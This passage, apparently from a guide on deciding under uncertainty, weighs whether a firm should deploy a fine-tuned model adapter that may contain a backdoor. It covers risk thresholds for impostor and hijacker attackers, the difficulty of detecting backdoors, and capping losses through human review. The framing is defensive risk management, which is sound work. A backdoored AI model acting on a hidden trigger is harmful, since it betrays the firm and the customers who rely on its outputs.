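| 1 in 570 | 1 in 11,150: accept | 1 in 620: reject |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,600: accept | 1 in 1,090: reject |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 196,000: accept | 1 in 10,900: accept |

If the firm is confident that the starting risk lies between 1 in 570 and 1 in 10,000, it doesn't need a more precise estimate when it faces only impostors, because its decision would be the same throughout that range. If it faces hijackers, the decision changes at around 1 in 4,600, so a better estimate would be worth getting. The exercise also helps the firm choose which input to investigate, since the mix of attackers matters more than the starting risk in most of this range.

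This reply fails when the range crosses the threshold and no affordable evidence would narrow it, or when the firm has to invent the ends of the range. There appears to be no count of backdoors in commercial fine-tuned models, partly because testers can't reliably find them. The firm might say that the risk for the adapter lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, but it may have no good basis for either limit. Even a count of past backdoors would be a weak guide, because attackers may choose a method that nobody has used before. And if several inputs are uncertain, combining their extremes can produce a range so wide that it supports any decision.

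The firm can limit its possible loss more easily than it can learn the true risk. If an employee checks every draft, the threshold in the earlier table is 1 in 21. The whole range of risk estimates, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, is below that, so the firm can use the model for drafting without a more precise estimate. For automatic refunds, the threshold is 1 in 501, which falls inside the range, so the firm should wait until it has better evidence or has capped the refunds.

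If the true risk were 1 in 10, even the decision to use the model for drafting would be wrong, and the calculation would not show the error. The firm should therefore record the range, the reasons for it and who chose it. Someone reviewing the decision after a failure could then judge whether the range was reasonable given what the firm knew at the time.
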